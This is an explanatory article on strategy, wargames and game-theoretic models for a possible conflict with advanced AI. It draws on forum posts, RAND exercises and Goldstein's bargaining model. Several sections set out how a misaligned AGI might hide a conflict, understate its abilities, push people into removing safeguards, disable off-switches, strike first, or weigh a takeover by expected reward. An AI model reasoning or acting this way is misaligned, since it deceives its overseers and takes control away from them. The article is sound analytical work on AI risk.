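# Planning for a conflict with advanced AI before it begins: strategy, wargames and scenarios

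## What does it mean to plan for a conflict with AI that has not begun?

Planning for a conflict with advanced AI means deciding in advance what people should do to prevent it, survive it or win it. People who work on this borrow from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from the wargames and scenarios that armed forces and companies use to rehearse a crisis. They have no past case to study, because no army has fought an AI system and no state has gone to war over one. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though researchers have not agreed on a definition.

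*More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War* (Ahrenbach, 2023), a short post on the online forum LessWrong, describes planning for a conflict with AGI as a game in which people make N moves before their opponent exists, and nobody knows how large N is. Ahrenbach expects an AGI whose goals conflict with people's to be so much more capable that, once it is built, people could no longer rely on any new move and would depend on what they had already put in place. He therefore treats the moves available now as probably the only ones that count. One of them is delaying the construction of AGI, which, unlike the others, makes N larger.

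Ahrenbach's post sets two conditions that rule out much ordinary strategy. The future opponent will probably know every move, so no defence may depend on people keeping its existence secret. And some people, out of conviction or self-interest, will try to undo what others have set up. Within those limits, Ahrenbach suggests chips that stop after a set amount of computation until someone enters a key, and treaties that pause development or require every chip maker to build in such a lock. He also suggests arranging threats in advance. Designers would give an AGI a strong preference for its own survival, then set up devices that would destroy it if people lost control. He raises the obvious objection that anyone who can reliably instil a preference for survival could presumably instil a preference for not killing people, which would make the threat unnecessary. He replies that survival is probably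 much easier to specify than human values, which are inconsistent, but he offers no test of this claim.

The post scored minus three on LessWrong and offers an argument without data, but it states the problem clearly. Its weakness is that it draws a sharp line between the time before the opponent exists and the time after. If capable systems arrive gradually, people will see the opponent's replies to some of their moves while they can still make others, and N will no longer have a clear meaning.

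Ahrenbach was responding to Thane Ruthenis, who had argued on the same forum that a war between humanity and an AGI would never look like a war to the people in it. Ruthenis expects no moment, as there is in films, when everyone recognises the enemy. Each warning sign would have an innocent explanation, and each person who might act on it would fear looking foolish. The AGI would have a respectable reason for every step by which it gained money or influence, and it would stay useful to enough people that shutting it down would always do some visible harm. Governments, companies and political movements would disagree about how to respond, and the AGI could make itself valuable to some of them. Ruthenis thinks it would need little more than human ability to succeed this way, because it could answer lobbying with better lobbying and lawsuits with better lawyers. On this view, the decisive date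 is the day when efforts to dislodge the system begin to fail by a small margin, which may pass without anyone noticing.

The claim assumes that an AI would gain more from hiding a conflict than it would lose. Hiding takes time and rules out many direct moves, so a system that could win quickly in the open would have little reason to do it. The claim also implies that planners should never expect evidence that the final stage has begun, an awkward consequence that Ahrenbach accepts. Suppose a quiet year is about as probable with a hidden conflict as without one. By the standard rule for revising beliefs, the odds of a conflict after that year are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities. That ratio is close to one, so the quiet year gives planners almost no information. It cannot count against Ruthenis's claim either, which is a reason to be cautious about the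 claim as well as about the calm.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a military writer published by Marine Corps University Press, calls its version of the idea "phantasmal war". In such a war, the damage comes from the breakdown of social cohesion and of a shared sense of reality, which the article ranks as far more devastating than bombs and bullets. Ruthenis's scenario requires less, because the AGI only has to use divisions that already exist.

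### Two kinds of conflict

"Conflict with AI" can refer to two different kinds of conflict. In the first, states fight each other over AI. One state might try to stop a rival's AI project, steal it, or exploit the trouble that AI causes in the rival's society. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran seven games about this kind of conflict between June 2025 and April 2026, the Societal Warfare games in its *Infinite Potential* series. The players acted as US policymakers. In the scenario, China ran an information campaign that exploited American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure.

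In the other conflict, people face an AI system that nobody controls. Writers describe such a system as misaligned or rogue, two terms that are easily confused. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. A rogue AI is one that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. A misaligned system may be harmless while a laboratory still controls it, and a technical fault may put a system outside anyone's control even if nobody would object to its goals. Ahrenbach and Ruthenis are both concerned with a misaligned system that is already rogue or becoming so.

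Some harm done with AI belongs to neither conflict because it is a crime committed by a person, whom the police can look for. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for the news site Axios on a hacker from China who allegedly used tools built on Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker also asked Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, for help finding places to sell the data.

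The two conflicts could also overlap. Ruthenis expects an AGI under pressure in one country to offer its services to a dictator or terrorist movement elsewhere in return for shelter, and its pursuers would then face a human opponent as well. Planners still have reason to treat the two conflicts separately, because they require different tools. A government has territory, a budget and officials who can weigh threats and offers. It is unclear whether a rogue AI would have anything comparable to lose, or whether anyone could make it an offer it had reason to believe.

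### How a rehearsal works

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and see the consequences, without real forces. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* describes a very large one, Global 21, which had more than 700 participants and ran for nine days, 20 hours a day. The US Naval War College held it in support of the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. In each turn of the college's traditional games, the players write orders for their forces, other participants carry out the orders as competent subordinate commanders on both sides, and experts determine the result of each clash. The next turn begins from those results. Deciding the consequences is called adjudication, whether it is done by written rules, an umpire or a computer.

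A tabletop exercise is a wargame in the form of a guided discussion. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* gives the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. A facilitator describes the attack, and each team explains how it would respond. RAND uses a similar format, which it calls "Day After". A further report from RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers 26 such games on economic crisis and on business and civil society. They were played between April 2025 and May 2026, typically with ten to 16 people for two hours. The crisis in such a game comes from a scenario, a detailed account of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not as forecasts.

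A small invented game shows what a turn involves. Three players play an energy ministry, an AI company and a neighbouring government. The umpire announces that engineers have found an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, on a power company's servers, and that nobody admits to having put it there. The ministry orders the servers shut down. The AI company asks for a day to study the agent first, and the neighbour cuts its data links. To adjudicate, the umpire puts the chance that the shutdown catches every copy of the agent at 60 per cent and rolls a ten-sided die, on which one to six means success. She rolls an eight. She tells the players that the servers are off, that a hospital has lost power and that a second copy is running abroad, and they begin the second turn from that position.

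Most of what happened in that turn depends on the 60 per cent figure, which the umpire made up. The adjudicators at Global 21 had a firmer basis for part of their work, because simulation tools with detailed models of units and their surroundings helped them decide whether one side had found and tracked some of the other's ships. A navy can check such models against real ships and sensors, but nobody has comparable measurements of an AGI.

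### Why people are rehearsing now

In late 2026 AGI remains, in RAND's words, hypothetical, but weaker systems already matter. If the account of the South Korean thefts is right, one person can do widespread harm with them, and anyone can download capable models and run them beyond their makers' control. Their abilities are uneven. Compton and colleagues, who used software to analyse their game, found that such tools can struggle to tell which of the players' decisions mattered. They call the software "super intelligence", but it is nothing like an AGI. Companies expect something worse and are rehearsing for it. According to Curi, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately working through the public and political revolt that would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many insiders told her that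 they expect a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The argument for governments to rehearse is that they may otherwise respond too slowly. RAND's researchers, who ran their games with RAND's own money and included former officials as players, warn that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the US government now has.

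None of this is evidence that the feared event will happen. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that the companies' exercises follow a script from thirty years of American debate about cybersecurity. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. News media then report the worry of serious people as a sign of the threat. According to Curi, the companies' planning is mainly a race to educate members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They are preparing far more for the politics of the weeks after a disaster than for a contest with an AI system.

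### Four difficulties

Planners for a war between states over AI, or for a conflict with a rogue AI, have no record of earlier ones to study, as a general who fears an invasion can study similar invasions. For a war between states, wars over other things provide a partial record, which is useful as long as AI does not change too much of what decided them. No such record exists for a conflict with a rogue AI, so a wargame umpire who gives an outcome a 60 per cent chance has to invent that figure.

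Planners also have no opponent to study. Naval officers who play the enemy in a wargame can read its doctrine and count its ships, but anyone who plays an AGI has to represent something more capable than themselves. Ahrenbach advises planners to assume a very powerful attacker, list what most needs protection and defend that. He adds that people will build this opponent and so could deliberately build weaknesses into it, an option ordinary strategists don't have. That would reverse the usual aim of AI security research, which is to make systems robust against attack, and anyone else who discovered a weakness could exploit it too. In a conflict between states, the opponents already exist, though the AI systems they would fight over may not.

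There may be no agreed sign that the conflict has started. Even with a human adversary, players in RAND's Societal Warfare games struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack apart in time to respond. A "Day After" exercise removes part of this difficulty because the facilitator tells the players that they are in a crisis. If Ruthenis is right, people in a real conflict with an AGI would get no such announcement. Ahrenbach's partial remedy is to say beforehand which acts will count as a sign, above all any attempt by an AI system to remove the defences that people built before it existed.

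States have usually learned from lost battles and often from lost wars, but people who lost control to an AGI might be unable to correct their mistake. How much this matters depends on how severe the early failures are. If the first systems to escape control are weak enough to contain, people can learn from them and repair their defences. But if the first serious failure is also the decisive one, every defence has to work without having been tested against a real system. Wargames are appealing here largely because players can lose and start again the same afternoon, but they learn the right lesson only if the umpire's rulings resemble what a real system would do.

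## What is gained by moving before the opponent exists?

Ahrenbach regards the moves people can make before an AGI exists as probably the only ones they can rely on. Whether moving first is also an advantage depends on what the later player can do with knowledge of the first move. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who shows her hand first will lose to anyone paying attention.

### Reasoning back from the last move

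In a sequential game, some players choose after others have moved. The standard way to solve one is backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003) describe in *Game Theory*. The analyst first finds the best choice for whoever moves last, then takes that choice as given to solve the move before it, and so on back to the start. The first player can therefore see where each of her choices leads, provided she knows what the others want.

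*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a small game in which player 1 gains by moving first. Player 1 chooses up or down, and player 2 chooses left or right. Up and left gives each of them 1 point. Up and right gives 3 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Down and left gives neither any points, and down and right gives 2 points to player 1 and 1 to player 2. If they choose at the same time, up is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 knows this and goes left, so each gets 1 point. But if player 1 can commit to down beforehand, a move she would never make if they chose at the same time, player 2 does best by going right, and player 1 gets 2 points. Economists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that set their output before their rivals do.

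The leader gains this advantage only if she cannot go back on her choice and the follower sees it before he acts. Merely announcing "down" achieves nothing, as Conitzer points out, because player 1 would still gain 1 by switching to "up" at the last moment. Player 2 knows this and goes left.

### An invented defence

Suppose people must decide, before an AI exists, whether to build a defence against it. The AI may turn out to be hostile. If it is, it sees what people have built and then attacks or holds back. In each cell below, the first number is the result for people and the second is for a hostile AI.

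| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Defence | −4, −2 | −1, 0 |

Backward induction starts with the AI's choice. If people haven't built a defence, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so it attacks. If they have, it loses 2 by attacking, so it holds back. People who work this out see that they will lose 10 if they don't build the defence and 1 if they do, so they build it.

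However, people do not know whether the AI will be hostile. If the chance of that is p, and a harmless AI never attacks, people without a defence lose 10p on average. If they build one, they lose 1 by building it and nothing more, because a hostile AI holds back when it sees the defence. Building is therefore better when 10p is greater than 1, which means p is above 10 per cent.

Now suppose that a hostile AI attacks anyway, because it misjudges the defence or does not mind its losses. People who have built the defence then lose 4 if the AI is hostile and 1 if it is harmless, an average of 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. When p exceeds 1 in 7, about 14 per cent, that is better than losing 10p.

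The gap between those two thresholds reflects the difference between deterring an attack and blunting it. A defence deters an attack if it leads the AI not to make one, and blunts an attack by reducing the damage, in this case from 10 to 4. Blunting accounts for 6 of the 9 points that the defence saves against a hostile AI, so building can still be worthwhile when deterrence fails. A weaker defence would depend much more on deterrence. If an attack on defended people still did 9 points of damage, the chance of a hostile AI would have to exceed 50 per cent for building to be worthwhile without deterrence, compared with 10 per cent with it.

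An opponent must know about a defence to be deterred by it, but the defence can blunt an attack either way. A hostile AI that didn't know about the defence would attack, losing 2 while people lost 4. Both would do better if the AI knew about it and held back.

### Threats and promises

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained why people might want to limit their own choices in this way. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats deterrence as the use of force that one hopes never to apply, in order to persuade an enemy that some course of action is against its own interest. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already described how to do this. He imagines a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him and would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher convinces nobody. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will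 forfeit $5,000 should he pay more than $16,000, any higher price becomes too much for him, and he only has to show the seller the contract. Schelling stresses that such a commitment is a pointless sacrifice unless the other side can see and understand it.

*Credible Commitments* (Slantchev, 2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who complies. Some threats are easy to believe because the threatener would want to carry them out anyway. Others are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the threatener too. Suppose people have no defence against an AI's attack but can retaliate afterwards. The AI gets 0 if it does not attack. If it attacks and people do not retaliate, it gets 5 and they get −10. If they do retaliate, it gets −2 and they get −11. Retaliating would leave people worse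 off, so a hostile AI that reasons backward expects them to do nothing, and it attacks. If retaliation is automatic and the AI knows it, the AI does not attack, because attacking would get it −2 instead of 0.

Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, while a defence that makes an attack fail deters by denial. Punishment leaves people in the example better off when it works, since they lose only the cost of the device. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), credited Schelling with showing that the capability to retaliate can be more useful than the ability to resist. That holds against an opponent that weighs its losses. If the opponent attacks anyway, people with only a threat lose 11, compared with 4 for people with the defence. Planners who do not know what kind of opponent they will face therefore have reason to prefer measures that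 still help if deterrence fails.

Schelling argues that every threat also carries a promise. The threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if the enemy expects to escape destruction by complying. An enemy that expects to suffer either way gains nothing from restraint, and if it fears a sudden disarming attack, it may strike first.

### What the opponent can see

The leader's advantage may need almost perfect visibility. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates it. In Conitzer's game, suppose that player 2 is sure player 1 will choose down, and receives a report of her move that is occasionally wrong. If the report is up, he assumes it is an error and goes right anyway. Player 1 can then choose up and collect 3, so player 2 was wrong to be sure. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*,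 reached a similar result when looking has a small cost, because a follower who is sure what he will find has no reason to look.

Other work makes Bagwell's conclusion less alarming. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that it depends on ignoring plans in which players randomise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a game much like Bagwell's, with signals of varying quality, in which experienced players did not behave as he predicted.

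Randomising also shows how much people gain from a visible defence in the defence example. If the AI is certainly hostile but cannot see whether people have built a defence, no pair of definite plans is stable. If people build, the AI holds back; if it holds back, they don't build; if they don't build, it attacks; and if it attacks, they build. The only stable outcome is that people build with probability 5/7 and the AI attacks with probability 1/7. People then lose about 1.43 on average, compared with 1 if they build a defence the AI can see.

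People can do better still if they decide at random whether to defend, and the AI learns the odds but not the result. If the probability of defence is slightly above 5 in 7, an attack loses on average, so the AI doesn't attack. Because people don't always have to mount the defence, their average loss falls to about 0.71. Analysts use the same idea in security games, where a defender spreads limited guards over many targets. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the usual argument for committing to odds in this way works only if the attacker watches the defender's actions over time before acting.

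*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) identifies a class of security games in which the best plan for the defender to commit to is also sound against an attacker who cannot observe it. The invented game has the same property, since the best odds are 5 in 7 either way.

This softens Ahrenbach's rule that no defence may depend on secrecy. People could publish a policy of random inspections and hide only the date of the next one. The method suits measures that people can repeat, but it doesn't help with a fixed defence such as a wall.

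A commitment can influence an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, and an AI that could read every plan would know. It would also see any record of officials doubting that they would follow through. Schelling warns that any loophole the threatened side can see weakens the threat, and an AGI might find loopholes that the planners had missed.

### Choosing the opponent's preferences

Game theorists normally take the players' preferences as given. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that a theorist who could change preferences might "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it, which would make the analysis trivial. AI designers try to shape what an AI wants, so the first mover here has an option the theory usually excludes.

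In the defence example, this means that people can partly control p, the chance that the AI is hostile. At 20 per cent, they lose 2 on average without a defence, so building one for 1 is worthwhile. If work on the AI's preferences reduced the chance to 8 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.8 and the defence would no longer be worth building. It would be hard to know whether the work had succeeded, because a hostile AI would have reason to look harmless.

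Ahrenbach sorts the available moves into physical, regulatory and game-theoretic ones. His physical moves build limits into chips, and his regulatory moves restrict development by treaty. These reduce what an AI can do or delay its arrival. His game-theoretic move is to arrange a threat in advance, which gives the AI something to lose. The threat need not be to the AI's survival. He imagines an AI that cares above all about a painting on the Moon. People on Earth could threaten to destroy the painting by remote control, which is much safer than threatening the planet. He notes that this could go wrong if the AI captured the people who hold the switches, kept them alive and killed everyone else.

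Suppose a successful attack is worth 5 to the AI and losing the painting is worth −20. If the AI attacks, people destroy the painting with probability r. If it behaves, they destroy it by mistake or in bad faith with probability f. Attacking is then worth 5 − 20r and behaving is worth −20f, so the AI holds back only if r exceeds f by more than 25 percentage points. Even a threat that is likely to be carried out won't deter the AI if false alarms are nearly as likely. If the AI cared more about the painting, so that losing it was worth −100, the gap would only need to exceed 5 percentage points. But the AI would also gain more by disabling the switches, a motive it would not have had if nobody had taught it to care about the painting.

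Ahrenbach himself objects that anyone who could instil such a preference could also instil one for not killing people, and this objection applies to the painting too. He replies that human values are harder to specify and that people would fight over whose values to use.

The reply has some force, but it compares the painting with the whole of human values, while the objection concerned only a preference against killing. Even that preference involves hard concepts, such as what counts as causing a death, but whoever decides when to destroy the painting needs the same concepts. Schelling argues that a threat must be tied to visible acts, with as little room for judgement as possible, and Ahrenbach likewise wants behaviour that a device can detect reliably. Defining that behaviour means specifying what the AI must not do, which is much of the problem that the threat was supposed to avoid.

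The threat would still be useful as a backup if the simple preference took hold and the harmless one did not. Ahrenbach has no evidence on how common such cases would be. If both preferences came from the same training and failed for the same reasons, the backup would usually be missing when people needed it. In a LessWrong comment, *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War*'s writer concedes that assuring mutual destruction would be "a lot more challenging" with an AGI than it was between nuclear powers.

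### Undoing one's own moves

People can often take back a move, unlike Conitzer's leader. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could offer the third party in the buyer's bet a small sum to cancel it, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000. The third party would collect nothing at that price, so he has good reason to accept. An AI constrained by a protection could similarly look for the people able to remove it. Ahrenbach suggests that it might wait for an important problem that it could solve only if people removed a particular protection. He expects that they would do so eagerly.

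Ahrenbach proposes that once an AGI exists, people should lose the ability to make any further moves, so that the AI has nobody to deceive or coerce. Only the measures already in place would operate. Schelling describes milder versions of the same tactic. Union leaders stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the employer can see that the leaders cannot accept less than they demand. A government negotiates under a law that its legislature will not meet in time to change. In each case the negotiators are stronger because they cannot give in, but they also cannot correct a mistake. Under Ahrenbach's plan, that would include mistakes about whether the AI was hostile at all.

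People may also be less able than their opponent to make binding commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. Schelling imagined a society in which only some people belong to a cult whose oaths are absolutely binding. Its members have the advantage because everyone else is merely haggling. People who face an AGI might move first and still have the same disadvantage as those outside the cult.

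### Moving now or waiting to learn

A commitment is strong because nobody can reverse it, which is also the reason to delay it. Waiting lets people learn more before they choose, and the value of keeping an option open is what they expect to gain from choosing with that knowledge. In the defence example, building now costs 1, even if there is only a 20 per cent chance that the AI is hostile. If people could wait until they knew whether it was hostile and still build in time, they would spend 1 only if it was, or 0.2 on average. Keeping the option open would then be worth the 0.8 they save on average.

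But the warning may come too late. Let q be the chance that it does. A hostile AI then causes a loss of 10 with probability q and 1 otherwise, so the expected loss from waiting is p(1 + 9q), where p is the chance of hostility. If p is 20 per cent, waiting is better than building now as long as q is below 4 in 9, about 44 per cent. If p is 50 per cent, q must be below 1 in 9. If Ruthenis is right that no recognisable warning will come, q is close to 1, and waiting amounts to having no defence. Someone who expects capable systems to arrive gradually, with visible failures along the way, will choose a much lower q and can reasonably decide to wait, even with the same estimate of p.

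Waiting also reduces the risk of building a defence against the wrong opponent. Suppose the defence has only an even chance of suiting the AI that eventually appears, and is useless if it does not. At a 20 per cent chance of hostility, building now then leads to an average loss of 2, the same as doing nothing. Learning about real systems would improve the odds of building a defence that works. All these calculations assume that people can estimate p, and planners who cannot need other ways to choose.

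People can make some decisions early and leave others until later. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that make partial commitments early and postpone a full one until they have learned more or become better at committing. People might do something similar by preparing a defence without building it. Suppose that q is 50 per cent, that preparations costing 0.2 reduce it to 10 per cent, and that the chance of hostility is 20 per cent. The average cost is then 1.1 for waiting unprepared, 1 for building now and 0.58 for preparing and then waiting. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever preparation is cheap and shortens the time needed to respond.

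Releasing an AGI may itself be irreversible, and if so, the value of keeping options open favours delay. Ahrenbach reaches this conclusion himself, and in the same LessWrong comments he calls not building AGI now the equilibrium move, meaning the one that players who reason correctly would choose. He accepts that an AGI with acceptable goals might prevent deaths that would occur during a delay, but answers that narrower AI systems could provide many of the same benefits. Delay also preserves everyone's options only if everyone observes it, because a government that stops alone can still lose its options through its rivals' actions.

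## Would a clash of interests with an AI lead to open conflict?

The hostile AI in the invented defence game could only attack or hold back, but opponents can usually also settle. Most states with conflicting interests do so, because a war would destroy part of what they were fighting over, and both can do better by dividing the whole. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this observation to build a model of why states sometimes fight anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to people and AI, and concludes that several of the conditions that normally keep the peace could be missing.

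### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything except a share d, which the war destroys. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d). B will accept any division that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most A can get without a fight is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range, meaning the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, lies between those two figures. If A has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, A's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects from a war, not the most that B would concede.)

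The upper limit minus the lower one is d, so the width of the range equals the share of the pot that war would destroy. Making A stronger shifts the range but doesn't close it. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, A could get between 0.72 and 0.92. According to Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*, costly war always leaves some settlements that both sides prefer, and the question is why states don't accept one. A grievance alone doesn't explain why they fight. If A has 0.3 of the pot today and expects 0.4 from a war, it has a reason to threaten one, but B would rather hand over another 0.1 than fight.

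The result requires that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over in any proportion, and that each side has someone who can make an agreement and keep it. Goldstein also restricts his argument to AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason about an opponent's choices, and are about as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The AI side would not need a government and could be a single system, many copies of one system or a company that AIs run. The conflict might resemble a civil war.

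### Disagreement about who would win

A settlement may be impossible if the two sides disagree about how likely each is to win. Goldstein expects many people to dismiss the idea that an AI could be a real opponent, which amounts to believing that they are certain to win. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, these people will insist on at least 80 per cent of it. An AI that puts its own chance of winning at 30 per cent will insist on at least 24 per cent. Together they demand at least 104 per cent of the pot, more than there is to divide.

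More generally, no settlement exists when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1/(1 − d), or 125 per cent in this case. If the war would destroy half the pot, the total would have to exceed 200 per cent, which is impossible, so overconfidence about winning could not cause a war by itself. It could still contribute to one, because people who expect to win easily often also underestimate how much the war would destroy.

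Goldstein lists several reasons why estimates of each side's chance of winning would be poor. A score on a multiple-choice test does not convert into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over information and computer networks instead of territory. Developers train AI systems without writing the systems' plans, so they can't look up how a system would fight. He accepts that this uncertainty alone would not cause a war, since both sides might be unsure in the same way. But he expects them to analyse the evidence differently, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

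An AI could also have a reason to understate its abilities. A way of breaking into a power grid, for example, is most valuable while nobody knows about it, and revealing it to win a better settlement would let people fix the flaw. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a war, research into how AI systems reach decisions, wargames, and AIs that analyse data much as people do. The tests would help only if an AI showed everything it could do during them.

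### When one side is growing stronger

A war can also start when both sides know the odds exactly, if the odds are about to change. Suppose people and an AI must divide a pot of resources worth 1 now and another later. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 now and p₂ in the second round. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and whoever wins a war now keeps what is left in both rounds. If nobody fights now, the AI makes an offer in the second round, and people either accept it or fight.

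If people fight now, they have a 70 per cent chance of getting 0.8 in each of the two rounds, which is worth 1.12. If they don't, they can get at most the whole first pot, and in the second round the AI will offer them only what they would expect from a war by then. That is 0.8(1 − p₂), where p₂ is the AI's chance of winning a second-round war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.8(1 − p₂) to people, which is less than 1.12 if p₂ exceeds 0.85. No bargain can then prevent war, because people do better to start a preventive war, one that a side begins because it expects to be weaker later.

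Such a war would also leave the AI worse off. If p₂ is 0.95, a war now is worth 0.48 to the AI, while peace is worth 0.96 even if it gives up the entire first pot. It would therefore be willing to promise people another 0.1 from the second pot. But once it was strong it would have no reason to hand that share over, and people would know this in advance. The promise is hard to believe for the same reason that threats are in Schelling's work.

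The 0.85 threshold depends on who has more bargaining power in the second round. If the two sides split the gains from avoiding a war equally, the threshold would rise to 0.975, and if people made the final offer, a bargain would always hold. But the threshold falls sharply when more is at stake later. With five later pots instead of one, a single jump in the AI's chance from 0.3 to just above 0.41 is enough to rule out a bargain. The 0.41 figure is more relevant for anyone who thinks control over a long future is at stake.

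The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose that over those six rounds the AI's chance of winning instead rises by ten points at a time, from 30 to 80 per cent. A bargain now holds in every round, because the AI can immediately compensate people for the small loss they are about to suffer. Goldstein cites 1996 work by Fearon that reached a similar conclusion about gradual shifts. He fears that AI's power will not grow gradually. More data and computing power have improved AI systems fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared abruptly as the systems grew, and AIs that improve other AIs could speed up the process further.

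Goldstein's historical example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The side gaining power may not wait for such an attack. An AI that expected people to start a preventive war would have a reason to strike first.

Some bargains themselves change the balance of power. Two countries may be unable to share a strategic height because whoever holds it will win the next war. Goldstein thinks an off-switch raises the same problem, since agreeing to have one weakens the AI and agreeing to remove it weakens people. There is also no obvious compromise over whether an AI may improve itself, because allowing even a little improvement allows a small shift in power.

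*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) estimates how much reward an AI could lose because people can switch it off. In the model, the AI earns a reward r at each step while it is running. There is a 1 per cent chance at each step that people shut it down, and the AI values a reward one step later at 99 per cent of the same reward now. Staying under human control is then worth about 50r to the AI. Seizing control is worth 99r minus any losses from doing so, so the AI gains from a takeover if those losses are less than about 49r.

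Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible when an AI would lose nothing by confronting people, because rational people will foresee the confrontation and try to shut the AI down first. But he assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, then even if it lost nothing by confronting people, it would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. His model also doesn't let the AI negotiate over the risk of being shut down. If people reduced that risk to 0.1 per cent per step, staying under control would be worth 91r to the AI, and a takeover would be worthwhile only if the AI lost less than 8r by confronting people. But to make that offer believable, people would have to give up some of their ability to switch the AI off, which they would want most if it turned out to be hostile.

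Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving AIs. In the two-round example, this keeps p₂ below the point at which bargaining fails. These limits require an agreement among the companies and states that build the systems, but rivalry pushes them to advance capabilities faster.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's worry about missing focal points is more about how far a war goes than whether it starts. A focal point is an obvious solution that people expect each other to recognise without discussing it. Schelling argued that wars stay limited partly because coastlines, borders and the difference between nuclear and other weapons give the two sides obvious places to stop.

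In Goldstein's version, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Human armies can expect restraint from each other because they have similar things to lose. An army has a reason to spare enemy cities if it wants the enemy to spare its own. An AI might have no civilians, cities or farmland to protect, and germs would not harm it. Its data centres might stand in the middle of human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people.

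Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. Designers could clearly separate military AIs from civilian ones, or give AIs bodies. People could grant AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any war would be about its borders. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing a list of "prices" for military acts. People might pair each city with a group of computers, which they would destroy if an AI attacked the city. But an AI that could copy itself elsewhere would lose little if people destroyed its paired computers. A territory would give AIs a base in which to grow stronger.

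Some of his remedies work against each other. He recommends building AIs with varied designs so that they would struggle to act together, just as a mob of twenty can't overpower a man with six bullets unless its members coordinate. He also suggests a democratic AI state, because democracies have almost never fought each other. Varied designs may prevent a rebellion, but AIs that can't coordinate also can't choose anyone to sign a peace agreement and make the rest obey it.

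### Trade and legal rights for AIs

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib developed one remedy in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They imagine that humanity and an AGI each decide once, at the same moment, whether to attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means trying to destroy the opponent or permanently remove its power. The first number in each cell is the result for people, and the second is the result for the AI.

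| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against an opponent that attacks, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, and against a peaceful one it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack, although both would have preferred peace, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a bleaker starting point than Fearon's model because an attack on an unprepared opponent succeeds completely, so the side that strikes first doesn't have to fight a war it might lose.

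Salib and Goldstein doubt that a law against harming AIs would change this. They propose that AIs, like companies, have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AIs could then trade in small amounts over a long period. Each side would risk little in any one deal, but would lose the gains from all later deals if it attacked.

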